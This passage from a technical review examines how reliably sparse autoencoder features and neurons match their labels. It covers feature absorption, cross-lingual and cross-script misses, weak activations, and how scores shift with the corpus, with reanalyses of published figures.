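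The features didn't fire on most of these snippets. The brain sciences feature didn't fire anywhere in a passage rated 10 for relevance, which described the growth of nerve fibres in the central nervous system. The tourist attractions feature missed a passage about Angkor Wat, and the transit feature missed a discussion of how to build tunnels. All of the snippets were real text, so the failures can't come from odd sentences written by a language model.

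Other features often fired where these did not. One tended to fire on text close to the word "brain", where the brain sciences feature often didn't fire. Another, which fires on descriptions of the history of tourist attractions, fired on all the top-rated tourism snippets. Turner and colleagues suggest that several features together represent a concept, with each covering some of the situations in which it comes up. If so, the model may well represent Angkor Wat as a tourist attraction, but through a feature other than the one with the obvious label.

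Chanin and colleagues' 2024 study of "feature absorption" offers one reason for such gaps. Training penalises an SAE for every activation. Suppose it has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. On a text about algebra, the SAE needs one fewer activation if the algebra feature also supplies the part of the vector that represents mathematics in general. The mathematics feature then doesn't activate on algebra, even though algebra fits its label.

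### New text that resembles the top examples

A label such as "brain sciences" may simply be too broad. The feature might respond to something narrower that the top examples share and the label leaves out. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by doing without labels. They gave a language model a feature's examples and asked for more text of the same kind:

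1. They searched 2 million tokens for text that activates the feature, and kept 15 examples. Ten had the highest activations, and the other five were a sample weighted towards strong activations. Each was a short excerpt with 10 tokens on either side of the activating one.
2. GPT-4.1 mini read the 15 examples, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote 10 new texts. Its instructions were to keep whatever the examples had in common and to vary only what they varied.
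3. The feature's sensitivity was the share of the new texts that activated it.

In early trials, Tian and colleagues also showed the model a label, but the feature then fired on fewer of the new texts. They believe some labels were too general and led the model away from the kind of text that activates the feature.

Their main test used an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. Of 10,000 randomly chosen features, 2,061 met their criteria, and most of these had high sensitivity. Average sensitivity among SAEs of this size was between 0.85 and 0.87. They also scored each feature's label automatically to see whether good labels go with high sensitivity, and 1,347 labels scored at least 0.9.

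| Sensitivity | Features with label scores of at least 0.9 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 82 | 6.1% |
| 0.2 or less | 23 | 1.7% |
| 0 | 8 | 0.6% |

About 94% of the features with high-scoring labels fired on more than half of their new texts, and eight never fired on them. Tian and colleagues offer a partial explanation for three of the eight. The new texts for these three began with the words that should have activated the feature, whereas the original examples had 10 tokens of context before those words. Only 1.5% of all the new texts began this way, but in about 30% the key words came after five tokens or fewer, and features failed more often with less context. Each score of zero is also based on only 10 texts, and a feature that fires on a quarter of such texts would miss all 10 about 6% of the time.

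The new texts seem to have been good imitations. People who didn't know which texts were real judged 79% of 62 new texts that had failed to be "indistinguishable" in kind from the original examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. A feature might still respond to a detail that neither people nor GPT-4.1 mini notice, but a label written by either would leave out that detail too, so the result is the same for somebody who relies on the label.

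The criteria for choosing features probably made the results look better than they would for features in general. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped activating when they shortened the text around the activating token. In the largest SAEs, this removed 79% of the features. The remaining features were fairly common and didn't need much context, so they were presumably the easiest to imitate.

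Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with size among smaller SAEs of seven designs, and the decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire. Absorption would explain this, since a larger SAE has more narrow features that can fire in place of broad ones.

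The average of about 0.86 is much higher than the precision of 0.64 in the neuron audit, and the brain sciences feature did not activate. These results may differ partly because the tests differ in how far the new text is from the top examples. Tian and colleagues asked for close imitations, Huang and colleagues covered the whole range of the label, and Turner and colleagues used any real text that was clearly on the subject. The studies also used different models and different kinds of unit. Testing a single feature in all three ways would show how quickly precision falls with distance from the top examples.

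### The same content in another language

*Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models develop during training, recommends testing an interpretation on text that has been changed to keep what the unit supposedly responds to and remove other cues that could have produced the same activations. Translating the text comes close to this when a label names a subject, because the content stays the same while nearly all the words change.

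Karne used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel writing, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. The two Serbian versions therefore have the same words in the same order. Claude Opus 4.6 also reworded each sentence, and native speakers checked and corrected the new versions.

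The features came from SAEs for Gemma 3 27B, and the labels from Neuronpedia. Karne paired a feature with a sentence if the feature fired on both the English original and the reworded Russian version. A language model then removed features whose labels were about spelling, grammar or a particular language instead of a subject. Karne measured the *miss rate*, the share of the remaining pairs in which the feature did not fire on another version of the same sentence.

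| Layer | English, reworded | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script | Cyrillic misses / Latin misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, features failed to fire on an average of 30.1% of sentences across the two Serbian versions, about four times the 7.3% for reworded English. A feature labelled "mice" fired on a sentence about diabetic mice in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Features at this layer still fired on about 70% of the Serbian translations, compared with about 4% of unrelated Serbian sentences.

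### Why the gap between languages is an upper bound

Karne's method of choosing pairs may exaggerate the difference between English and Serbian, because every pair in the test had already passed in English and Russian, but none had to pass in Serbian to be included.

Suppose a feature fires on 70% of the sentences about its subject in each of three languages, English, Russian and Serbian, but on a different 70% in each. Suppose also that rewording a sentence within a language never changes whether the feature fires. If we keep only the sentences on which it fires in both English and Russian, it will miss none of the reworded English or Russian sentences but 30% of the Serbian ones, even though it works equally well in all three languages. If we had selected on Serbian and Russian instead, the 30% miss rate would be in English.

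In this invented case, selection alone produces a gap of 30 percentage points, more than the real gap of about 23 points at layer 53. Karne therefore describes the differences between languages as upper bounds. The real gap still shows that firing depends on language as well as content, since a feature that responded only to content would have no gap. But it doesn't show how much worse features are in Serbian than in English. Repeating the test with pairs selected on Serbian and Russian would help separate the effect of selection from the effect of language.

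The comparison between the two alphabets avoids this problem because Karne didn't select on either Serbian version. At layer 53, features missed Cyrillic Serbian 1.35 times as often as Latin Serbian (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48). Karne suggests that this reflects the model's training data. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages in a large public crawl, and by one estimate about 70% of Serbian text online is in Latin script. The model's tokeniser also splits the Cyrillic version into about 15% more tokens. Karne found that the difference in token counts explained only 3% of the variation in how many active features the two versions of a sentence shared. However, that calculation covered all active features and did not measure misses.

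The gap also grows with depth, although Karne selected pairs in the same way at every layer. This fits what Andrylie and colleagues found in Llama 3.2 1B, where features shared by at least nine of 15 languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers, and features specific to one language in the middle and late ones. Two of their last-layer features were specific to English, meaning they fired less than half as often in any of the other 14 languages, but neither label mentioned English. One label described conversational fragments, idioms and filler words, and the other described numbers, dates and punctuation in formal writing.

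### What counts as a miss

Karne recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence, which will usually be a full stop. A feature could therefore fire on a Serbian word earlier in the sentence and still count as a miss. This affects every version in the same way, but it means the test doesn't measure whether the feature would fire anywhere in a Serbian text. Someone monitoring a model for deception would probably check every token, and might find fewer misses.

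Many of the missed sentences also didn't contain the labelled subject, so the feature hadn't failed to recognise it. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that in 92% of them, the label at least partly described the feature's top examples on Neuronpedia. But the labelled subject was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences, and clearly present in 42%. In the other cases, the feature had fired on English and Russian versions of a sentence that didn't fit its label. For instance, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, which fits the label loosely at best.

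These cases are errors of recall in English and Russian, but the features' failure to fire in Serbian is arguably what the label predicts. Multiplying the miss rates by 58% would not properly correct for them, because Karne checked only sentences that the features had missed, and the subject may also be absent from many of the sentences on which the features fired. The check also had only one annotator, who knew which script each feature had missed.

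The choice of labels made little difference. Karne got similar script ratios with labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and when using all the features regardless of their labels. The experiment therefore mainly measures how consistently features respond to the same content. A better-worded label could warn the user about a gap in Serbian, but it couldn't make the feature fire on the text it misses.

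The gap also appeared in smaller models. In the last layer tested, the average miss rate for Gemma 3 12B was 33% for Serbian and 10% for reworded English. For Gemma 3 1B, the rates were 54% and 6%. Karne didn't test labels for models outside the Gemma family.

### From text to pictures

Pictures differ more from the original text than any translation does, but some labels still hold for them. Templeton and colleagues describe a Golden Gate Bridge feature that fires on pictures of the bridge, although its SAE was trained only on text. Their feature for security flaws in code also fires on pictures of people getting past physical security measures, and their feature for software backdoors fires on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. If anything, the two software labels were too narrow, since a reader of "unsafe code" wouldn't expect a picture of somebody climbing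 a fence.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature also did well across languages. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In each language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. That looks better than the results for Serbian, but a sentence that defines a famous bridge is a very easy test. The tourist attractions feature from the same study did not activate on the passage about Angkor Wat.

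Templeton and colleagues also tested a feature by writing inputs that could have contradicted its label. The feature fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, which suggested the label "typos". It also fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It did fire on division by zero, which involves no typo. The label "errors in code" fitted all of these results. Features for basic programming syntax transferred less widely, often carrying over from Python to Java but not to Haskell, which is less closely related.

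The pictures are limited evidence because Templeton and colleagues chose the features for being interesting and show pictures that activate them. These examples suggest that recall can be good on images, but they don't establish much about precision. To measure precision, Templeton and colleagues would have to collect many pictures that fit a label and count how many activate the feature. They also found a group of features that fired strongly on many pictures regardless of content. To find features that respond to a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, they first had to exclude those that also fired on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. A label based on text wouldn't reveal that these features fire on almost any picture.

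## What do the weaker activations show that the top examples hide?

The top examples are a tiny part of the text that activates a unit, even within one corpus. Neuronpedia's refusal feature fires on about 0.020% of the 122 million tokens in its reference corpus, or roughly 24,000 tokens, so the 20 strongest are fewer than one in a thousand. An explainer that reads only those 20 has no evidence about the others. Researchers can find out what it misses by giving it some of the weaker examples from the same unit and corpus.

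### Labels from across the range

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing examples for more than 500 SAE features. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, read 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. These were the top examples, a random sample of all activating excerpts, or a sample from every *decile* (each tenth of the activating excerpts, sorted by activation).

The scorer then used each label to recognise activating excerpts (detection) or correctly marked tokens (fuzzing) in a set of 100 activating excerpts, ten from each decile, and 100 excerpts that didn't activate the feature. Labels from top examples had lower average scores on both tests. With them, the scorer was better at ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature but missed more of the text that does. Scores for all the labels fell as activations got weaker, and they fell fastest for labels from top examples. The two broader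 samples led to very similar scores, which isn't surprising, because 40 random excerpts include four from each decile on average.

A test that used only strong excerpts would have hidden this difference, as Paulo and colleagues point out.

### "Buffer", "buffet" and "Buffy"

Two features from Gemma 2 9B show that a broader sample can help a great deal or do serious harm.

| Feature | Excerpts the explainer read | Label, shortened | Detection | Fuzzing |
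|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer, layer 8 | Top examples | Something that separates, shields or protects | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Buffer, layer 8 | Whole range | Separation in space or time, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Food, layer 32 | Top examples | Food and events with food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food, layer 32 | Whole range | Words near prepositions, articles and terms for possession or quantity | 0.54 | 0.57 |

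The buffer feature's top examples include a buffer zone between Syria and Jordan, buffers in the blood, and video that buffers. Its weaker examples include Easter buffets, Civil War buffs, the television character Buffy, and a council that "rebuffs" somebody. A scorer with only the first label has no reason to expect the feature to activate on "buffet". If the scorer correctly rejected all 100 non-activating excerpts, a detection score of 0.74 means it recognised only 48 of the 100 activating ones. The same calculation gives 86 for the broader label.

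The broader label may still be more complicated than necessary. Nearly all the excerpts that Paulo and colleagues show for this feature contain the letters "buff", although one is about cushioning a blow. "Words containing *buff*" would be shorter and would also cover "rebuffs", but nobody appears to have scored it.

For the food feature, the label from the whole range scores little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The label from top examples scored 0.89 on a test that gave every decile equal weight, so the scorer must have correctly classified at least 78 of the 100 activating excerpts. Most of the weaker excerpts therefore fitted the food label too. The explainer was given such excerpts but didn't identify what they shared, presumably because food was less prominent in them. A better explainer might have found the pattern in the same sample. It would have helped less with the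 buffer feature, because the top examples contained no buffets.

### How much of a unit's effect comes from weak activations?

A label that fails on weak activations might still be good enough if those activations hardly affect the model. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. No equally complete test seems to exist for a language model.

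They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how the model's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 pictures. The neuron's impact on a picture, $I(x)$, combines the two changes, each as a share of the model's total. They then sorted the pictures from strongest to weakest activation and calculated how much of the neuron's total impact came from the first fraction β:

$$TI(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N}|I(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|I(x_{(i)})|}$$

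If every picture mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact.

| Strongest pictures included | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, last group of layers | Share of activation in an exponential distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.32% | 0.27% |
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% | 39% | 33% |
| 50% | 77% | 85% | 85% |

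Pictures in the top 0.2% had almost eight times the average impact, but they are so few that they account for only 1.5% of the total. The first row corresponds to 15 pictures, as many as one well-known labelling method uses.

The last column is calculated for comparison. It assumes that activations follow an exponential distribution, in which larger values are progressively rarer, so the top fraction β holds β(1 − ln β) of the total activation. The close match with the measured impact may be a coincidence, since the measurements average over many neurons with different distributions. But the calculation shows that stronger activations can have larger effects, in direct proportion to their size, while most of the total effect comes from inputs too weak to be among the top examples. If the refusal feature's activations had this distribution, its 20 strongest tokens would hold about 0.7% of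 its total activation.

The impact figures probably somewhat overstate how much the weakest activations matter. Oikarinen and Weng add up absolute values, so small random changes count as impact whether they help or harm the model. The figures also don't apply directly to SAE features, which are zero on nearly all text. Setting a feature to zero where it is already zero changes nothing, so a comparable experiment would have to rank only the text that activates it.

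A neuron can also respond to something different at weaker activations. One ResNet-50 neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so the label "skiing" would not fit its weaker examples. Another responded to birds throughout, and a label such as "birds" would fit its weaker examples even though the kind of bird changed with the strength of the activation.

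### Are weak activations in language models just noise?

In a one-layer language model, a feature's effect on the scores for the next token is almost exactly proportional to its activation. Bricken and colleagues therefore argue that interpreting strong activations correctly matters most. They think the same probably holds in larger models but say there is no conclusive argument for it.

Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script in a one-layer model. Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens on which the feature's activation was above 5, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active. Only 0.13% of all tokens in the data were in Arabic script, so even a token with barely any activation was about 190 times as likely as an average token to be Arabic (0.25 / 0.0013). When they set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text both where the feature had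 been strongly active and where it had been about half as active, though the effect was smaller in the second case.

Some activations look like noise because the test used to check them misses real examples. Bricken and colleagues identified DNA sequences with a simple program that looked for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. Many of the DNA feature's weaker activations were on text that the program didn't recognise as DNA. Nearly all the cases they examined were in fact DNA sequences, for example one with spaces between groups of letters.

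An SAE's own errors can also cause weak activations. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature's direction may be at a slight angle to the direction the model uses. Suppose the angle is 20° and a second concept lies in the direction of the error. Text that expresses the intended concept with strength 10 then gives an activation of 10 cos 20° ≈ 9.4, and text that expresses the second concept equally strongly gives 10 sin 20° ≈ 3.4. The top examples would show only the intended concept, and the second would appear further down the ranking. A label based on the top examples would correctly describe the concept the model represents but miss that the feature also fires on the second one.

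Some SAEs suppress such activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that a JumpReLU SAE sets an activation to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that feature, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A threshold of 4 would remove the second concept in the example. But thresholds don't remove every secondary meaning, since the buffer feature comes from a JumpReLU SAE and still fires on buffets.

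In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* reconstructed the model's vectors more accurately with fewer active features per token. This suggests some weak activations are unnecessary. However, the improvement came from combining their removal with a change to the training penalty, and it was in the reconstruction, not the model's output.

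*SuperActivators* (Goldberg, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for concentrating on strong activations. The researchers used labelled text and pictures to find directions for concepts such as joy, then looked for the activation threshold that best showed whether a text or picture contained the concept. For a collection of emotional comments, the best thresholds typically let through only the strongest 2–10% of the tokens that belonged to the concept. The other tokens' activations overlapped too much with those in text without the concept. On one set of sarcastic texts, this method reached an F1 score of 0.87, compared with 0.74 for the next best method. For a second set, the best threshold let through about 40% of the tokens. The best thresholds also let through a larger share for SAE features, perhaps because training has already set many weak activations to zero.

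These results support using strong activations to detect a concept, but they don't show that a label based on strong activations also describes the weak ones. If anything, the overlap suggests that it doesn't, because many moderately active tokens come from text where the concept is absent. The cut-offs are also much lower than those for top examples. The strongest 10% of the refusal feature's active tokens would still include more than 2,000 tokens.

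### Testing the examples without a label

A label can score badly on weak examples because the label is poor or because the examples have little in common. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separated these possibilities by leaving out the label. They used SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, another very small language model:

1. Choose a feature and one decile of its activations.
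2. Take four excerpts from that decile and one excerpt that doesn't activate the feature.
3. Highlight the activating tokens in the four excerpts and random tokens in the fifth.
4. Ask a person or a language model to find the excerpt that doesn't belong.

Across 56 features, people were right 65% of the time, and 78% of the time in the highest deciles, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy in the weakest decile was up to 20 percentage points lower than in the strongest, but still well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% even in the weaker deciles. The drop in accuracy means that weak examples have less in common, so part of the decline in label scores probably comes from the features themselves.

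Paulo and Belrose were themselves the human judges in this experiment, and they saw only 10 to 20 sets of excerpts for most features. Their accuracy correlated strongly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's across features, at about 0.84. But the test measures only whether excerpts have something recognisable in common. A judge could easily tell four sentences with "buffet" highlighted from a fifth without it, and could do the same with "buffer". Accuracy could therefore be high in every decile even if the feature's meaning changed from one decile to the next.

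Paulo and Belrose tested for such changes with a second version, in which all five excerpts activated the feature but one came from a different decile. If a feature only marked whether one concept was present, all five should look alike, and accuracy should be close to 20%. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among four very strong ones 51% of the time, but it found a very strong example among four very weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

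This asymmetry would make sense if strong examples were typical of the feature and weak ones were more varied. An unusual example stands out among four typical ones, but a typical example among four varied ones may look the least out of place, so the model picks one of the others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features aren't simple on-off signals for a single concept. The experiment doesn't distinguish a feature with several unrelated roles from one that responds less and less strongly to looser versions of the same idea.

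### Are top examples enough for a monosemantic feature?

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary neurons in two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, and found that methods that rely on top examples did poorly. If a unit responds to only one thing, though, its strongest examples might be all an explainer needs. The paper's supplement proposes something like this for SAE features.

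They asked online workers whether pictures fitted a neuron's label, and estimated the correlation between the answers and the neuron's activation over the whole collection. Checking all 50,000 pictures for one label would have cost about $600, so they used 180 pictures per label and three workers per picture. They favoured pictures that were likely to contribute most to the correlation, and corrected for this by giving those pictures less weight. For example, a picture that was ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be under random selection counted a tenth as much.

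They tested five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each model. They combined the workers' answers either by majority vote or by starting with an estimate for each picture from SigLIP, a model that estimates whether a picture contains a concept. The table averages the results for the two classifiers.

| Method | Basis for the label | Correlation, with SigLIP | Correlation, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
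| Linear Explanations | Predicting activations on all pictures | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Mostly the strongest 100 or so pictures | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| INVERT | How highly pictures of a concept rank among all pictures | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| MAIA | An AI agent's experiments, starting from strong pictures | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model's description of strong pictures | 0.10 | 0.09 |

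Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations probably did best because it was the only method designed to explain the whole range of activations. They attribute the weak results of MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect partly to labels that fit the most strongly activating images too narrowly.

The ranking is weaker evidence about the activation range than it looks. Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so including SigLIP's estimates in the scoring may favour that method. Its lead is much smaller with a majority vote. INVERT also uses every picture but did no better than CLIP-Dissect. The five methods differ in many other ways, whereas Paulo and colleagues changed only the examples. Even the best labels did badly, with a correlation of 0.21, which corresponds to less than 5% of the variance in activations.

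The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that methods based on language models might do better on SAE features, because these features are more monosemantic and top examples may describe them better. The results for language models support this only in part, since Paulo and colleagues' experiment used only SAE features and labels from top examples still did worse on average. Top examples may mislead even when a feature is monosemantic. If the buffer feature responds to the letters "buff", it arguably responds to one thing, but its top examples also share a narrower meaning that the weaker ones lack. An explainer that sees only "buffer" can't tell whether the feature responds to the letters or the meaning.

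Top examples were enough to label the food feature, and they may be enough for many of the features that Paulo and Belrose found interpretable at every level of activation. But the top examples of the food and buffer features look equally coherent, so a researcher has to test the labels on excerpts with weaker activations to tell the two kinds of feature apart.

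## How much do labels and scores move when only the corpus is changed?

Bolukbasi and colleagues compared BERT's top sentences across corpora by eye. In July 2026, Sinie van der Ben and three colleagues at ETH Zürich published *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, which makes an automated comparison for SAE features. They kept the features and the explainer the same, changed the corpus, and recorded each feature's new label and scores.

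### The same features on four corpora

Van der Ben and colleagues used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a multilingual chat model from Switzerland. Both SAEs were trained on the Pile. The researchers took 10,000 excerpts of 32 tokens from each of four corpora: the Pile, C4 (filtered web pages), Wikipedia and GitHub code. For each feature and corpus, Google's Gemini Flash read up to ten top excerpts, wrote a label, and scored it on simulation, detection, fuzzing and *purity*. Purity is high if the texts that clearly express the label also have the highest activations.

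The appendix describes four features in detail. The labels below are shortened, with simulation scores in brackets. The first two features are from Pythia and the others from Apertus.

| Feature | Pile | C4 | Wikipedia | GitHub code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3070 | Products, services, technical processes (0.81) | Promotional text for businesses (0.74) | Disclosures or directives (0.44) | Comments in assembly language (0.74) |
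| 7223 | Bacterial species and infection (0.87) | Diseases, viruses, bacteria (0.88) | Diseases and medical conditions (0.69) | Computer viruses (0.79) |
| 63699 | Headings and titles (0.68) | Physical properties of objects (0.77) | Attribution of statements or beliefs (0.82) | Assembly language (0.82) |
| 4081 | Titles and headings (0.68) | The end of a phrase (0.81) | Passive constructions with "by" (0.64) | Assembly language (0.48) |

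Feature 7223 seems to have a single meaning, or at least to respond to one family of words, and three of its labels have nearly the same meaning. Feature 63699 looks much more like BERT's neuron 221. Its four labels have no obvious connection, yet all four get good simulation scores. With GitHub as the corpus, three of the four features, from two models, have a label about assembly language (low-level program code). Perhaps a few unusual files fill many of the top-ten lists there, as a few odd questions did on Quora.

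The labels for feature 63699 could score well because each corpus supplied both the examples for writing a label and the text for scoring it. The experiment didn't test the "headings" label on code or the "assembly language" label on Wikipedia. The activating texts in the detection test were the top ten, apparently the same ones the explainer had read. The scores therefore measure how well each label fits its own corpus, so steady scores don't show that a label would work on the other three.

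### Steady averages, unsteady features

Suppose feature A scores 0.9 on the Pile and 0.5 on C4, while feature B scores 0.5 on the Pile and 0.9 on C4. The average is 0.7 on both corpora, although each feature's score has changed by 0.4. To detect such changes, van der Ben and colleagues used the *intraclass correlation* (ICC):

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

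The first variance measures lasting differences between features, and the second measures how much a single feature's score changes from one condition to another. If every feature had the same score on every corpus as it had on the first, the ICC would be 1. If a feature's score on one corpus did not help predict its score on another, the ICC would be about 0, and an estimate of it could be slightly negative by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor.

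They also calculated the ICC for three other changes: redrawing the examples from the same corpus, replacing Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, and paraphrasing the label. The table gives the result for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Examples from the same corpus | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
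| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

All eight values for the corpus are poor, but the mean detection score on Pythia changed little: 0.655 on the Pile, 0.671 on Wikipedia, 0.673 on C4 and 0.688 on GitHub code. Detection was highest on code, which van der Ben and colleagues had chosen as the corpus least like the SAE's training text. The mean simulation score varied more, from 0.705 on the Pile to 0.567 on code.

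Simulation and detection were fairly stable in the last two rows, where the texts stayed the same, and unstable in the first two, where the texts changed. So these scores depend much more on the test texts than on the label's wording. Fuzzing was unstable in every row.

### Do the same features come out on top?

Researchers often want a short list of features with good labels, to study further or to use for steering a model. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared the ten highest-scoring features on each pair of corpora. If *A* and *B* are two such lists, their overlap is

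$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. They then divided *J* by the value expected for random lists, which is *k*/(2*N* − *k*) for lists of *k* features out of *N*. They call the result *lift*, and a lift of 1 means the lists agree no better than chance.

For simulation scores on Pythia, the lift was 0.68, which is below chance but based on very few shared features. With 190 features active on all four corpora, two random lists of ten would share 10 × 10/190 ≈ 0.53 features on average. Across the six pairs of corpora, about three shared features would be expected by chance, and a lift of 0.68 corresponds to about two. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 2.63, so there is no evidence that the lists agree more or less than random lists would.

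The main text gives 0.68 as the lift between the Pile and C4 "on both models", but the appendix gives it as the Pythia average over all pairs of corpora, with an Apertus average of 0.97. A single pair couldn't have a lift of 0.68 with this many features, because the lift would be 0 if the two lists shared no features and about 1.9 if they shared one. The published figures therefore don't show how well the lists from the Pile and C4 agree.

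Detection did better, with a lift of 4.3 on Pythia and 9.2 on Apertus. At these lifts, the lists of the ten best features by detection on two different corpora share about two features on Pythia and four on Apertus.

### How much of the movement is sampling noise?

A feature's score can change between corpora because the feature behaves differently on different kinds of text, or because each corpus provides a new handful of excerpts. Van der Ben and colleagues accept that a low ICC between the Pile and GitHub code may reflect domain-specific features. They argue that such features can't explain the instability between the Pile and C4, since both are general web text, so they attribute it to noise. The premise is doubtful, because the Pile also contains code, books and academic papers. Their better evidence for noise is that scores mostly didn't change more between corpora that were less alike,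 although they had expected them to.

For a more direct test, van der Ben and colleagues redrew each feature's examples five times from the same corpus. Each time, they took ten excerpts at random from the feature's top 100 and had Gemini Flash write and score a new label. The ICC for simulation scores was slightly below zero on both models, lower than when the corpus changed. If scores agree this poorly when the corpus stays the same, the low ICC across corpora is not evidence that the kind of text matters.

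The two ICCs aren't quite comparable, though, because the formula used for redraws lowers the ICC more when the average score of a whole redraw shifts than the formula used for corpora would. Applying the corpus formula to the published means and standard deviations gives ICCs of roughly 0.07 for redraws on Pythia and 0.03 on Apertus, compared with 0.03 and 0.16 for changes of corpus. The conclusion still holds on both models, since redrawing was about as disruptive as changing the corpus on Pythia and more disruptive on Apertus.

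The shifts in the average are strange in themselves:

| Mean simulation score | Redraw 1 | Redraw 2 | Redraw 3 | Redraw 4 | Redraw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

Each Pythia mean covers about 240 features, so choosing excerpts at random for each feature should move it by only about 0.02. It moved by more than 0.6, and the two models' means rose and fell together even though the models have different SAEs and features. Something about each redraw must have affected all the features at once. One possibility is a shared random seed that picked the same positions from every feature's list of 100, but the paper doesn't discuss the pattern. Part of the instability in simulation scores therefore seems to come from the procedure, not from the features or the text.

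The simulation score also differs from the one Bills and colleagues introduced. The paper describes it as a correlation over tokens, but the published prompt asks Gemini Flash for only one number per text. If the correlation covers 20 texts, as detection does, the score of a useless label would have a standard error of about 1/√19 ≈ 0.23. This may be why one Pythia feature's simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 across five redraws, even though its label was always about algebraic equations and variable assignments and its detection score was 0.65 every time.

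Detection scores give some evidence that the corpus matters. On Pythia, the published figures imply that a feature's detection score typically varied by about 0.11 when the corpus changed and by about 0.05 when only the examples changed. With ten activating and ten silent excerpts per score, that is a difference of about two excerpts in 20 compared with one. The two ICCs, 0.15 and 0.18, do not reflect this gap because the ICC measures a feature's movement relative to the differences between features, so it can be low even when scores hardly move. For fuzzing, even the ICC was clearly lower on Pythia when the corpus changed.

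But the redraws aren't an ideal control, because their examples came from the top 100 excerpts, while the corpus test used the top ten. This matters a good deal, since the mean simulation score on Pythia was 0.71 for the Pile's top ten but averaged only 0.19 over the redraws. A cleaner experiment, which Van der Ben and colleagues didn't run, would split the Pile into random halves, take the top ten from each, and check whether the scores differ less between the halves than between the Pile and C4.

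### Are the labels themselves similar?

Van der Ben and colleagues report that labels stayed similar in every condition, and conclude that similar labels don't show that scores are stable. They measured similarity in two ways. The first turns each label into a vector with a small model called E5-small-v2 and takes the cosine between the vectors. The second, BERTScore, matches the words of two labels using vectors from a language model. Labels from different corpora had an average cosine of 0.84 on Pythia and 0.82 on Apertus.

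The appendix doesn't report how similar unrelated labels are, and both measures give high scores to almost any pair of texts. Hugging Face's *E5-small-v2* page says cosines usually fall between about 0.7 and 1.0, and advises users to look at the order of the scores, not their absolute values. BERTScore gives "who are you" and "look at the dogs" a precision of 0.86 in *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum.

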